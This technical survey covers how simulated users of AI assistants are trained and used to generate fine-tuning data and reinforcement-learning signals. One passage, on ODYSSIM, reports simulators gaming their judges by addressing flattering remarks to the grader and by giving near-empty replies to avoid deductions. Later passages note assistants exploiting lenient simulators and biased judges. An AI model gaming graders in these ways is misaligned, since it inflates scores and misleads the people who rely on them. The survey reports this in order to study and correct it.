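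Wu and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of text, including book reviews, political comments, emails and WildChat conversations. A judge scored how well each simulated reply matched the key points of the real one, on a scale of 0 to 100. HumanLM scored highest on all six, on average 16.3% above the best alternative. The gain was smallest on WildChat, the only one of the six that involves an assistant, where HumanLM scored 6.08, reinforcement learning on whole replies scored 5.83 and UserLM-8b scored 2.47. At these scores, no method came close to reproducing what a given person would say next. The WildChat models had no user profiles, because the data do not identify users precisely enough.

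In a separate study, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of their own response. They rated HumanLM's version the most similar in 41.4% of cases, whereas three equally good models would each come first in about a third. This is evidence that the method captures opinions, but little evidence of how well it simulates someone's behavior over ten turns with an assistant.

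### Asking users what they were thinking

HumanLM's descriptions of a user's state are guesses, and the judge can check them only against the user's words. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected users' own notes on why they sent a message and how they felt about a reply. It recruited 1,058 people to spend ten minutes on each of two tasks of their choice with an unnamed assistant, which was one of 20 models. The participants wrote 10,174 private notes across 2,155 conversations.

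The notes contain much that the messages leave out. A judge rated how well each message covered the user's reaction to the previous reply, from 1 for no overlap to 5 for full coverage, and the average was 2.00. The notes showed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. When three leading models inferred the notes from the conversations, their agreement with the real notes on a similar five-point scale averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though they could usually see the user's next message when inferring a reaction.

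Jin and colleagues then had the same three models predict users' next messages. Adding the notes to the conversation history raised the average similarity to the real message from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Knowing a user's motives therefore helps prediction, but most of what the user will type remains unpredictable even with the notes. Writing notes may have changed how participants behaved, since someone who has to explain a reaction may form a sharper one. The notes also leave out reactions that participants were unaware of. The dataset does not yet come with a simulator trained on it, but Jin and colleagues suggest training one to predict thoughts and messages together.

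Naous and colleagues tried something close to this with artificial notes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and wrote an evaluation of each assistant reply from the user's point of view: a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant had followed the instruction, whether the user was critical, and what any criticism was about. The simulator learns to write this evaluation, $z_t$, before the message itself:

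$$P_\theta(z_t, u_t \mid g, h_t) = P_\theta(z_t \mid g, h_t)\,P_\theta(u_t \mid z_t, g, h_t).$$

They trained Google's Gemma 3 base models of three sizes and tested them on 4,000 held-out conversations, half of which contained a criticism. At the middle size, 12 billion weights, the evaluations made the text more lifelike. A score comparing ten statistical properties with those of human text, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.77 with plain imitation to 0.86. A prompted model of the same size scored 0.51. But the simulator became slightly worse at criticising when real users did, with an F1 score of 73.0 against 74.4 for plain imitation. At the largest size, its F1 score was lower than even the prompted model's, at 69.9 against 72.4.

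The ratings were more successful. On 909 conversations in which people had rated the assistant, the 12B simulator's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the prompted model. A simulator that rates replies can also supply the reward for training an assistant, and doing so took less than half the computation of using a separate judge.

It is doubtful whether Gemini's notes resemble what the users thought. In the *ThoughtTrace* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the three models at inferring reactions, but it averaged 2.87 out of 5. The notes can still help a simulator write consistently, but they are not a reliable record of why people acted as they did.

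### Matching the course of a whole conversation

HumanLM and plain imitation both train on one reply at a time, with the earlier user messages taken from a real person. When the simulator runs on its own, it continues from its own earlier messages, so a small error at the second turn can lead to a conversation unlike any in the logs. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) therefore scores entire conversations.

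The data are chats between customers and businesses on a mobile app, with 8,040 conversations for training and 3,866 for testing. A conversation counts as a conversion if the customer gives contact details. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled each customer message with an intent score, a number for how ready the customer seemed to commit. The user model first learns by imitation to write the score and the message. It then talks to the business's actual assistant and receives one reward if its final intent score matches the real customer's and another if its scores follow a similar course over the conversation.

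The second reward has to allow for differences of pace. Suppose the real customer's scores were 1, 2, 2, 4 and the simulated customer's were 1, 2, 4. A turn-by-turn comparison would find a mismatch at the third turn, although both customers went through the same stages. Chen and colleagues use dynamic time warping, a method that stretches one sequence to fit the other without changing the order. Here it matches the simulated 2 with both real 2s, so the total mismatch $D$ is 0. The reward is

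$$R_{\text{traj}} = \eta\,\exp\!\Big[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|\hat T - T|}{T}\Big],$$

where $T$ and $\hat T$ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, here 4 and 3. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how severe the penalties are, and $\eta$ reduces the reward if the scores hardly change during the conversation.

| Simulated customer | Conversion rate | Same outcome as the real customer |
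|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompted | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, prompted | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| HumanLM's method, same data | 13.2% | 57.4% |
| TRACER (7B) | 50.5% | 79.2% |
| Real people | 51.2% | – |

The imitation-only row shows most clearly what next-turn training misses. The model's conversations looked fairly human, but its customers gave their details about a quarter as often as people did. Annotators who compared a real conversation with a simulated one picked out the real one 61.8% of the time for the imitation-only model, above 98% for prompted general-purpose models, and 49.5% for TRACER, which is no better than guessing.

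Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Without the reward for the course of the conversation, the simulator still reached the real customer's outcome 77.4% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the full method in the same set of runs. TRACER was also trained and mainly tested with a single assistant that follows a fixed sales procedure, so the results show less about how its simulated customers would respond to a different one. Chen and colleagues also tried seven other assistants. Ranking them by conversion rate with TRACER gave almost exactly the same order as with human role-players (rank correlation 0.955), but the role-players weren't real customers deciding whether to buy something for themselves.

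### Learning from written criticism

A score can show that a simulator's message was poor, but not why. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Ditto*, a method in which a judge also writes comments, for example that a simulated user was too polite. The model then uses the comments to make a second attempt. Both attempts enter the same GRPO group, so a successful second attempt makes similar behaviour more likely in future, when no comments are available.

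Ditto is an 8B Qwen model trained on SOUL, a collection of ten tasks. Two of the tasks simulate users of an assistant, and one of those draws on the UserLM tests. The others include playing characters from novels, making a pupil's mistakes in maths, and working out what people in a story know. Training with ordinary GRPO raised the average score from 0.533 to 0.678, and training with written comments raised it to 0.726. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.663. Ditto beat GPT-5.4 on six of the ten tasks, including both user simulation tasks.

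Three of those six wins came on puzzles about who knows what, which have correct answers. A model can improve on these by reasoning better without reasoning more like a person. Models can already do much better than the people they are supposed to imitate, as on the Norwegian reading test, so a model with a high average on SOUL is not necessarily a good simulated user.

*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach with far more data, combining 62 public datasets into 21.4 million interactions. The sources include WildChat, online discussions, film dialogue and psychology experiments. Where a dataset did not describe the speaker, a model wrote a description from the first 60% of the conversation, so that the description could not reveal how the conversation ended. The team first trained an 8B Qwen base model to predict the human text in this collection. They then used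 reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of 23 tasks, and trained a single final model on the specialists' best outputs.

That model, OSim-8B, averaged 64.6 across the 23 tasks, close to GPT-5.5 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 65.5, and it was best or joint best on eight of them. Its lead was largest on the test derived from UserLM, where it scored 90.1 and the best general-purpose model scored 72.1. The first stage alone gave an average of 41.1. On HumanLM's WildChat test, that stage lowered the score from 12.0 to 7.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.2. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a model can learn how people write without learning what they would say. The UserLM team got better results starting from base models than from assistants, but Zhou and colleagues found that the starting point made little difference after training on their much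 larger collection.

During reinforcement learning, the simulators learned to exploit their judges. In a task about social skills, between 20% and 25% of outputs contained remarks aimed at the judge, such as saying that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Another judge deducted points for errors, so the model shortened its replies to phrases like "I'm fine", which contain nothing to mark wrong. The team added a detector for remarks aimed at the judge. To discourage the very short replies, it changed the scoring and rewarded realistic length. Both problems largely disappeared. However, the final benchmark uses the same judges as training, so any unnoticed exploit would also raise the reported scores.

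### A simulator for each person

All of these models learn mainly from many people at once. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, who had written about 1,000 messages each while chatting with fictional characters. The simulators share one large Qwen model with fixed weights and use no written profiles. Each person gets an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained only on that person's messages and the points at which they left a conversation.

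To test the simulators, the team replayed real conversations not used in training and generated the next message at each of the person's turns. A judge then compared the real and simulated messages and picked the one it thought was human. It picked the simulated message 56.1% of the time on average, with a range of 48% to 68% across the five people. Guessing would give 50%. When a different model was prompted with a written profile of the person, the judge picked its messages only 24.2% of the time.

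A message can seem human without resembling the person being simulated, so a second judge compared each simulated message with other messages by that person and rated the match in expression and behaviour out of 100. The adapters averaged 77.6 and the prompted model with a profile averaged 61.7. Both tests supply the real conversation before each simulated message, so neither measures whether a simulator still resembles the person after generating twenty turns itself. The method also needs far more text from one person than most logs contain.

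### What logs leave out

WildChat's users found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and were willing to have their conversations published. The collection records each user's country but little else about them. It identifies people only by a hashed IP address, a scrambled code for their internet connection. Several people can share a connection and one person can use several, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, treats WildChat's user-level results with caution. The study also reports huge spikes of activity late in the expanded version of the collection that do not look like conversation, and it excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. A user model trained on the whole collection may therefore learn partly to imitate automated scripts.

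LMSYS-Chat-1M, the main alternative, has similar gaps. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), it covers 25 assistants and up to 210,000 IP addresses but has even less information about the users. Some of its conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare assistants, and people trying out a chatbot may behave differently from people who need its help. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even their 62 datasets lean too heavily toward English and Western cultures to represent people in general.

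The conversations are also short. Jin and colleagues found that more than 60% of WildChat conversations contain only one message and one reply, while the median conversation in *ThoughtTrace* has eight messages. WildChat therefore provides many examples of first questions for training a user model, but relatively few of long attempts to get something done.

The assistants in the logs are old as well. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes that the original million conversations date from April 2023 to May 1, 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They therefore contain no reactions to an assistant that works for an hour and returns a finished program. A user model trained on them will still produce a reply to such an assistant, but nothing in its training data shows whether a person would say the same.

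Logs also don't record why a conversation ended. Users stop typing both when they get a perfect answer and when they give up, and UserLM-8b's training data mark both endings with the same token. A simulator can learn from this how often people leave at a given point, but not whether they left satisfied. Researchers can ask recruited participants, as in *ThoughtTrace*, but these participants are working for pay within a time limit, and in *ChatBench* they did not choose their own questions. Because logs and studies with recruited participants have different weaknesses, a developer who has both can at least check one against the other.

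Consent varies between datasets. WildChat's users opted in, and *ThoughtTrace*'s participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. HumanLM's training data include YouTube comments, Amazon reviews and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, none of which was written to train a simulator. Wu and colleagues removed identifying details, as did Zhou and colleagues, who also deleted duplicate conversations because a model is more likely to memorise text that it sees repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues also warn that realistic simulators could impersonate real people. That risk is greatest for models like the five personal simulators, which learn to write as one particular person.

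## Extending logged conversations into fine-tuning data

Logs record reactions only to the replies the assistant gave, but a developer can use a simulated user to guess how the same person would have reacted to others. The developer cuts a logged conversation just before one of the assistant's replies, has the assistant generate several alternatives, and has the simulator and the assistant continue the conversation from each one. The part before the cut is called the prefix, and each simulated continuation is called a branch. The developer then uses the branches' scores to choose which replies go into the training data.

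### Three branches from one log

In the example of the customer with the cracked kettle, the developer cuts the log after the customer has given an email address and the order record has shown that the refund window closed last week. The assistant has three candidate replies, including the logged one, and the simulator continues the conversation twice from each. Under a scoring rule made up for this example, a conversation earns 1 point if the customer accepts something the shop's policy allows, and loses 0.1 points for each further message the customer writes.

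| Reply after the cut | What the simulated customer does | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (logged): "The refund window has closed. I can offer store credit." | Refuses, then accepts a new kettle / refuses and leaves | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.35 |
| B: "The refund window has closed. Would you like a new kettle or store credit?" | Takes the kettle / asks about delivery, then takes the kettle | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 |
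| C: "Sorry to hear that. Can you describe the damage?" | Describes it, refuses credit, accepts a kettle / describes it, refuses credit and leaves | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.25 |

These scores produce three training records. The input to each is the real conversation up to the email address.

| Type of record | Reply to learn | Reply to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | B | – |
| Preference pair | B | A |
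| Preference pair | B | C |

A and C do not form a pair because a gap of 0.1 between averages of two runs each could easily be chance. The developer uses the simulated continuations here only to set the scores, then discards them. Other designs keep the best continuation as a new training conversation, so that the assistant also learns from its later replies. A log with four assistant replies can be cut in four places, so it would yield four fine-tuning examples and eight preference pairs if every cut went like this one. The developer can check only branch A against a real customer's response, because the log records how the customer answered it.

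A common way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $a^+$ and $a^-$ for the preferred and rejected replies, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the assistant before this training. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right),$$

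where $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the assistant moves from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to where it started, than the rejected one.

### Looking one turn ahead

Human raters usually compare single replies, and a clarifying question may do badly in such a comparison because it has not answered anything yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead rated a question by what the assistant could do with the answer. Suppose two people ask who won the football final, one meaning American football and the other soccer. A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 1/2. Asking which sport they mean lets the assistant satisfy both, and scores 1. In general, with $k$ simulated users who each want an answer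 $y_i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{EM}(\hat y_i, y_i),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is what the assistant finally tells user $i$ and EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. The simulated users came from collections of search queries to which several annotators had given different correct answers.

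Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 out of 100 for overlap with the annotators' answers when fine-tuned to answer directly, and 31.5 when fine-tuned to ask questions. Adding preferences from a standard reward model, which rates single replies, lowered the second score slightly to 30.9, while adding preferences based on the simulated outcomes raised it to 36.5. On two other models, preferences based on simulated outcomes beat those from the reward model by 4.5 and 4.4 points. However, the models trained to ask questions do so every time. A version of Llama 3 that could choose whether to ask scored only 29.1, and it still asked more often than not.

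To avoid overfitting to one simulator, Zhang and colleagues simulated the user with a small trained model during training and with GPT-4 during testing. This was sensible, but GPT-4 had also written the example conversations for training, so the two simulators were probably alike. Both also worked from a specific intended answer, whereas a real person may not know that the question has several meanings. This is early work, limited to a single clarifying question and answers of a few words.

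### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to several further turns and to writing, programming and maths. They value a reply by the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid h_t, u_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_{>t}\sim(P_U,\,\pi)}\big[R^*(\tau_{\le t}, \tau_{>t}, g)\big].$$

Here $\tau_{\le t}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply $a_t$, and $\tau_{>t}$ is a simulated continuation. Playing every conversation to its end would be expensive, so the average covers three continuations of at most two rounds each. The score of a conversation $\tau$ is

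$$R^*(\tau, g) = S(\hat y, y_g) - \min(\lambda n, 1) + I(\tau).$$

$S$ compares the finished product $\hat y$, such as a program, with a reference solution $y_g$. The user has to read and write $n$ tokens, and $I$ is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant is. For programming and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a thousand tokens subtract half a point.

Looking ahead can change which reply is rated higher. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply contains questions about which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the questions got a higher multi-turn score because the user's answers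 led to a correct program.

To produce training data, GPT-4o-mini played the user and GPT-4o the assistant. At each turn, the software ranked several replies, stored a preferred and a rejected one, and continued the conversation from the preferred one. Each kind of task had 500 training conversations of about five turns. The conversations started from tasks rather than logs, so even the prefixes were simulated, but the same procedure works on a real prefix. The simulated user had instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. In the writing task, it also had the finished article that the user supposedly wanted, which is much more than most writers have when they start.

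Wu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B. The version in the last column generated new branches during training as the assistant changed.

| Test with simulated users | Untrained | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's overlap with the target article (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
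| Judge's rating of interactivity when writing, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The abstract reports an average task improvement of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The much larger gain in interactivity is weaker evidence, because training rewarded the assistant for a similar rating. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both training and testing.

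In a test on another collection of questions, the assistant trained on programming alone asked for clarification of ambiguous questions 52.8% of the time, up from 16.3% before that training. But it answered clear questions directly only 72.3% of the time, down from 90.4%, so it was asking many unnecessary questions.

The study with people is the strongest evidence for the method. Each of 201 paid participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. They exchanged at least eight rounds of messages with the assistant, rating it along the way and the document at the end. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document in the top band, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Participants praised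 CollabLLM's questions, although one complained of having to repeat information.

So training with an imperfect simulator can help real users, at least when they write short documents. The study does not show how much the look-ahead contributed, because no participant used an assistant trained the same way but on immediate rewards. That comparison exists only with simulated users, where the look-ahead did better. The eight-round minimum may also have favoured an assistant that asks questions, since participants could not take a first draft and leave.

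A later rerun found much smaller gains. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the published code to Google's Gemma 3 4B, using the version that trains on pairs prepared in advance. Maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%, and the writing score rose only from 32.2 to 33.1. Gemma had less to gain on the maths task because it started far ahead of Llama, and the rerun served as a baseline for a competing method. Still, the result suggests that the original gains depend partly on the starting model.

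### Generating whole conversations

A developer can also have a simulator hold complete new conversations instead of branching. In *PlatoLM*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023) trained a user model called Socratic on 20,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Socratic learned to predict the human's messages rather than the assistant's, as UserLM-8b later did. It then talked to GPT-3.5, and a new assistant learned from GPT-3.5's side of the transcripts.

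Socratic could invent its own opening or continue from a real first exchange. With 10,000 conversations for each assistant, the results on MT-Bench, a set of two-round questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, were:

| Source of the training conversations | MT-Bench score | User messages a detector took for human |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.91 | 84% |
| Socratic, continuing a real opening | 5.65 | 78% |
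| Socratic, inventing the opening | 5.33 | 67% |
| ChatGPT prompted as the user, continuing a real opening | 5.32 | 27% |

A real opening and a trained simulated user therefore both helped on this test. But on two other benchmarks, which test only single replies, the assistant did better when Socratic generated its own openings. Real conversations still gave the best results on MT-Bench. The benchmarks also measure the quality of answers rather than how well people get on with the assistant. One of the role-play simulators in a later paper, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), also starts from a real first message, taken from WildChat, and simulates the rest.

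Tool-using assistants need stricter checks, since a pleasant conversation can end with the wrong booking. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the correct outcome before the conversation starts. A model writes a customer's request and the tool calls that would fulfil it. Software runs those calls and checks them against the shop's policy, and a panel of models votes on whether they match the request. Rejected tasks go back to the first model with comments, which raised the share of usable tasks from 28% to 70%. The system builds harder tasks by joining several approved ones for the same customer and checking the combination.

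Next, a simulated customer talks to an assistant, usually GPT-4o. The customer knows the request but not the tools. Each task gets up to three attempts, and a conversation enters the dataset only if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the required information, which happened in 67% of simulations. To keep the customer from drifting off the request, the simulator writes four versions of each message and criticises them before choosing one. That change alone raised GPT-4o's average success on retail tasks from 62.8% to 67.0% and reduced the variance between runs from 11.1 to 2.6.

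A 70B model trained on these conversations and other tool-use data completed 56.2% of *τ-bench* tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52.9% for GPT-4o. A student model can outperform its teacher in this way because it is trained mostly on the teacher's successes. However, the training tasks used the same tools and policies as *τ-bench*, so the result mainly shows skill in the benchmark's two customer-service domains. The model also scored highest on a separate tool-use benchmark, which suggests that some of the skill transfers, although the other training data may explain part of that result.

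### Rewriting logged decisions

The method closest to the kettle example starts with real conversations and replaces individual decisions in them. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. Many of the attempts failed, so a model trained to imitate them would be poor at raising money.

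A language model reads a whole conversation, including how it ended, and suggests a better reply at each point. Hindsight helps because, if the other person later says that charities waste money, the model can suggest a reply that addresses that worry sooner. A separate model, fine-tuned on the real conversations, then writes the rest of the conversation after the new reply, and another model estimates the donation. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the continuation model because prompted models wrote replies that were too agreeable and too formal. They also trained a "hard" version on the quarter of conversations with the smallest donations and used it for some of the continuations.

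The enlarged dataset, five times the original size, feeds offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of decisions and results without trying anything live. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the donation to expect if the assistant writes $a$ at point $s$ and continues well, and $V(s)$, the value of the best continuation from $s$. The trained assistant then chooses according to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))},$$

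where $\pi_\beta$ is a model that imitates the data and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimates count. The further a choice falls short of the best one, the more probability it loses. This lets the assistant combine a good opening from one conversation with a good recovery from another.

Hong and colleagues compared this assistant with one trained by the same algorithm on conversations that GPT-3.5 had written from scratch, which is a fairly direct test of whether starting from real data helps. With simulated donors, the average donation was $0.85 for the assistant trained on rewritten logs and $0.64 for the one trained without real data. With 15 real people, the averages were $0.57 and $0.52, and individual donations varied by far more than this $0.05 difference. The benefit of starting from real conversations is therefore clear only in simulation, where half of the donors had instructions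 to be unfriendly or sceptical.

Recommender systems face the same shortage of data, though their users usually respond by clicking. *Simulating User Feedback for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator of artificial shopping logs to supplement real ones. In *Mirroring Users* (2025), a recommender trained on records of films or games offers each user ten items, a language model picks one on the user's behalf, and the recommender trains again with that choice included. In *SimTrace* (2026), an agent guided by a real user's recorded activity uses a copy of a website to generate entire web sessions.

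### Drift along a branch

A simulated message that no real customer would send becomes part of the history for every later turn. Wang and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let $\delta_i$ measure how far the simulator's responses at turn $i$ differ from real users', let $H$ be the number of turns, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward available at any turn. Then

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

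If the error is the same $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is $3\delta$ for two turns and $55\delta$ for ten. This worst case assumes a reward at every turn. When only the final outcome is rewarded, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, an early error affects one reward instead of all the remaining ones, so the limit grows only in proportion to $H$.

Short branches from real data are the standard remedy, and the best evidence for them comes from simulated robots. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, started branches of $k$ steps at states that the robot had actually reached. They showed that performance in the real environment falls short of performance on the branches by at most

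$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_m\right).$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is how much the robot's behaviour has changed since the data were collected, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error. Longer branches depend less on the old behaviour, so the $\epsilon_\pi$ term shrinks, but the $\epsilon_m$ term grows with every step. On a hopping task, one-step branches kept much of the benefit, 200-step branches did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step branches were too inaccurate to learn from. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the branch length using an estimate of where the model is reliable.

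A robot's step lasts a fraction of a second, so these numbers do not translate into turns of conversation. In CollabLLM, extending the look-ahead from one round to three generally improved results. But the simulator used in training also played the user in the test, so the test would not have penalized an assistant for adapting to the simulator's errors. Simulators trained to continue from their own messages, like the TRACER model of Chen and colleagues, could make longer branches safer.

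### Filters, variety and judges

Keeping only successful conversations changes the mix of users in the training data. Suppose an assistant talks to 100 patient simulated customers and 100 terse ones, and succeeds with 90 of the patient ones and 40 of the terse ones. Only 31% of the 130 successful conversations involve terse customers, and those are probably the easier terse customers, so the assistant trains mostly on people it could already serve.

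When Hong and colleagues trained an assistant to imitate only the top quarter of the rewritten conversations, people donated $0.35 on average, compared with $0.57 for the full method, and rated its naturalness 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8. They blame the lack of failures in the training data, which they say left the assistant too optimistic and pushy after a refusal. But the two assistants were also trained with different algorithms, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap. Prabhakar and colleagues also discard their failed conversations, but suggest using them as the rejected side of preference pairs.

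Variety can shrink even before filtering. On Kong and colleagues' measure of vocabulary variety, real users scored 35.5, while Socratic scored 31.6 when it invented its openings and 36.8 when it continued real ones. Prompted ChatGPT scored 48.1 from the same real openings, but the detector classified few of its messages as human, so a high variety score does not make a simulator realistic. Real openings help maintain variety, and so can a deliberate search for different kinds of user, as in Persona Policies.

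A judge that shares the simulator's biases adds a further risk. If both are biased towards long, polite answers, the simulated customer thanks the assistant for one, the judge scores it highly, and the exchange enters the training data without an independent check. Checking a database or a program's output avoids this, but works only for tasks with a known correct result. Using different models for different roles may also help. In one PlatoLM experiment with three base models, each assistant scored lowest when its simulated user had the same base model, though some of the differences were small.

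Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case of an assistant adapting to a lenient simulated user. On the document task, live training against a prompted simulator lowered Gemma's score from 32.2 to 26.1. Training against a simulator fine-tuned on example conversations raised the score to 34.6 instead. A larger Qwen model played the user in those conversations. The experiment therefore shows that a better simulator helps, but not that the simulator behaved more like a person, although the paper describes the fine-tuning as aligning it with human behaviour.

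## Reinforcement learning against a simulated user

Stored branches and preference pairs go out of date as the assistant learns, because they come from an earlier version of it. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the assistant talk to the simulated user throughout training, as the last version of CollabLLM did for a few turns at a time. The assistant can then find strategies that no log contains, but it also gets thousands of chances to find behavior that a particular simulator rewards by mistake.

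### One update, step by step

The training software picks a task, such as the refund for the cracked kettle, and has the assistant hold several separate conversations about it with the simulated customer. The conversations differ because both models draw their words at random. A judge or a database check scores each one. The software then makes the assistant's replies in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely, and moves on to the next task with the slightly changed assistant.

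GRPO turns the scores into training signals here the same way it did when HumanLM used it to train a simulator. A conversation with score $R$ gets the advantage $A = (R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group.

Suppose four conversations about the kettle score 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10. The mean is 6. The squared distances from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

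| What the assistant did | Score | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the policy and offered a new kettle | 8 | +2 | +1.41 |
| Offered store credit, then a new kettle | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Asked for a description of the damage, then offered a new kettle | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Offered store credit until the customer left | 4 | −2 | −1.41 |

Every token the assistant wrote in the top conversation gets an advantage of +1.41, even its greeting. The two middle conversations change nothing, although both customers got a kettle. The customer's words are only context, so training does not make them more or less likely.

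A further rule keeps each update small. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated assistant, divided by its probability when the assistant wrote it. Training maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before.

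Only relative scores matter in this calculation. If all four conversations score 9, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing, so a customer who is happy with any reply is useless for training. Scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, so a judge's slight preference, or one unusually agreeable run of the simulator, can affect training as much as a real difference in skill. Chance differences like these even out over many tasks, but the assistant adapts to a consistent bias in the simulator.

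### Dividing the reward among turns

A single score for a whole conversation does not show which reply earned it. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of dividing the credit among replies. They built eight environments in which a language model plays the user and fixed rules decide whether the assistant has made progress. In one environment, the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of. In others, it works out a hidden rule that turns one number into another, finds out a traveller's preferences, argues the user out of an opinion, or serves customers from *τ-bench*. The assistant can send a message, search for information or submit an answer, and the rules can award points at any turn.

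Suppose the assistant asks two useful questions and then gives the right answer, so that the three turns earn 0, 0 and 1. The four schemes would assign these values:

| Scheme | Question 1 | Question 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: keep the rewards as they are | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalised: give each turn the same value, here the total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward-to-go: add later rewards, shrunk by a factor $\gamma = 0.8$ per turn | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
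| Exponential mapping: rescale each reward to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The advantage of a turn is its value minus the group's average conversation score, divided by $\sigma$. If that average is 0.5, the naive scheme gives both questions a negative advantage, so training discourages the questions that made the answer possible. Reward-to-go gives both a positive advantage. Qian and colleagues found that the naive scheme quickly led to training collapse, which they attributed to overly sparse rewards.

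The conversation's own score can be a plain sum of its rewards or a discounted one,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t,$$

which favours early progress. In the example, the plain sum is 1 and the discounted score is 0.64, while a correct answer on the first turn would score 1 either way. With assistants of four and eight billion weights, this choice affected the results more than the division among turns did. Fine-tuning the assistant on example conversations beforehand also proved essential. Without it, training stalled early, and in some gyms the improvement from including it was over 100%.

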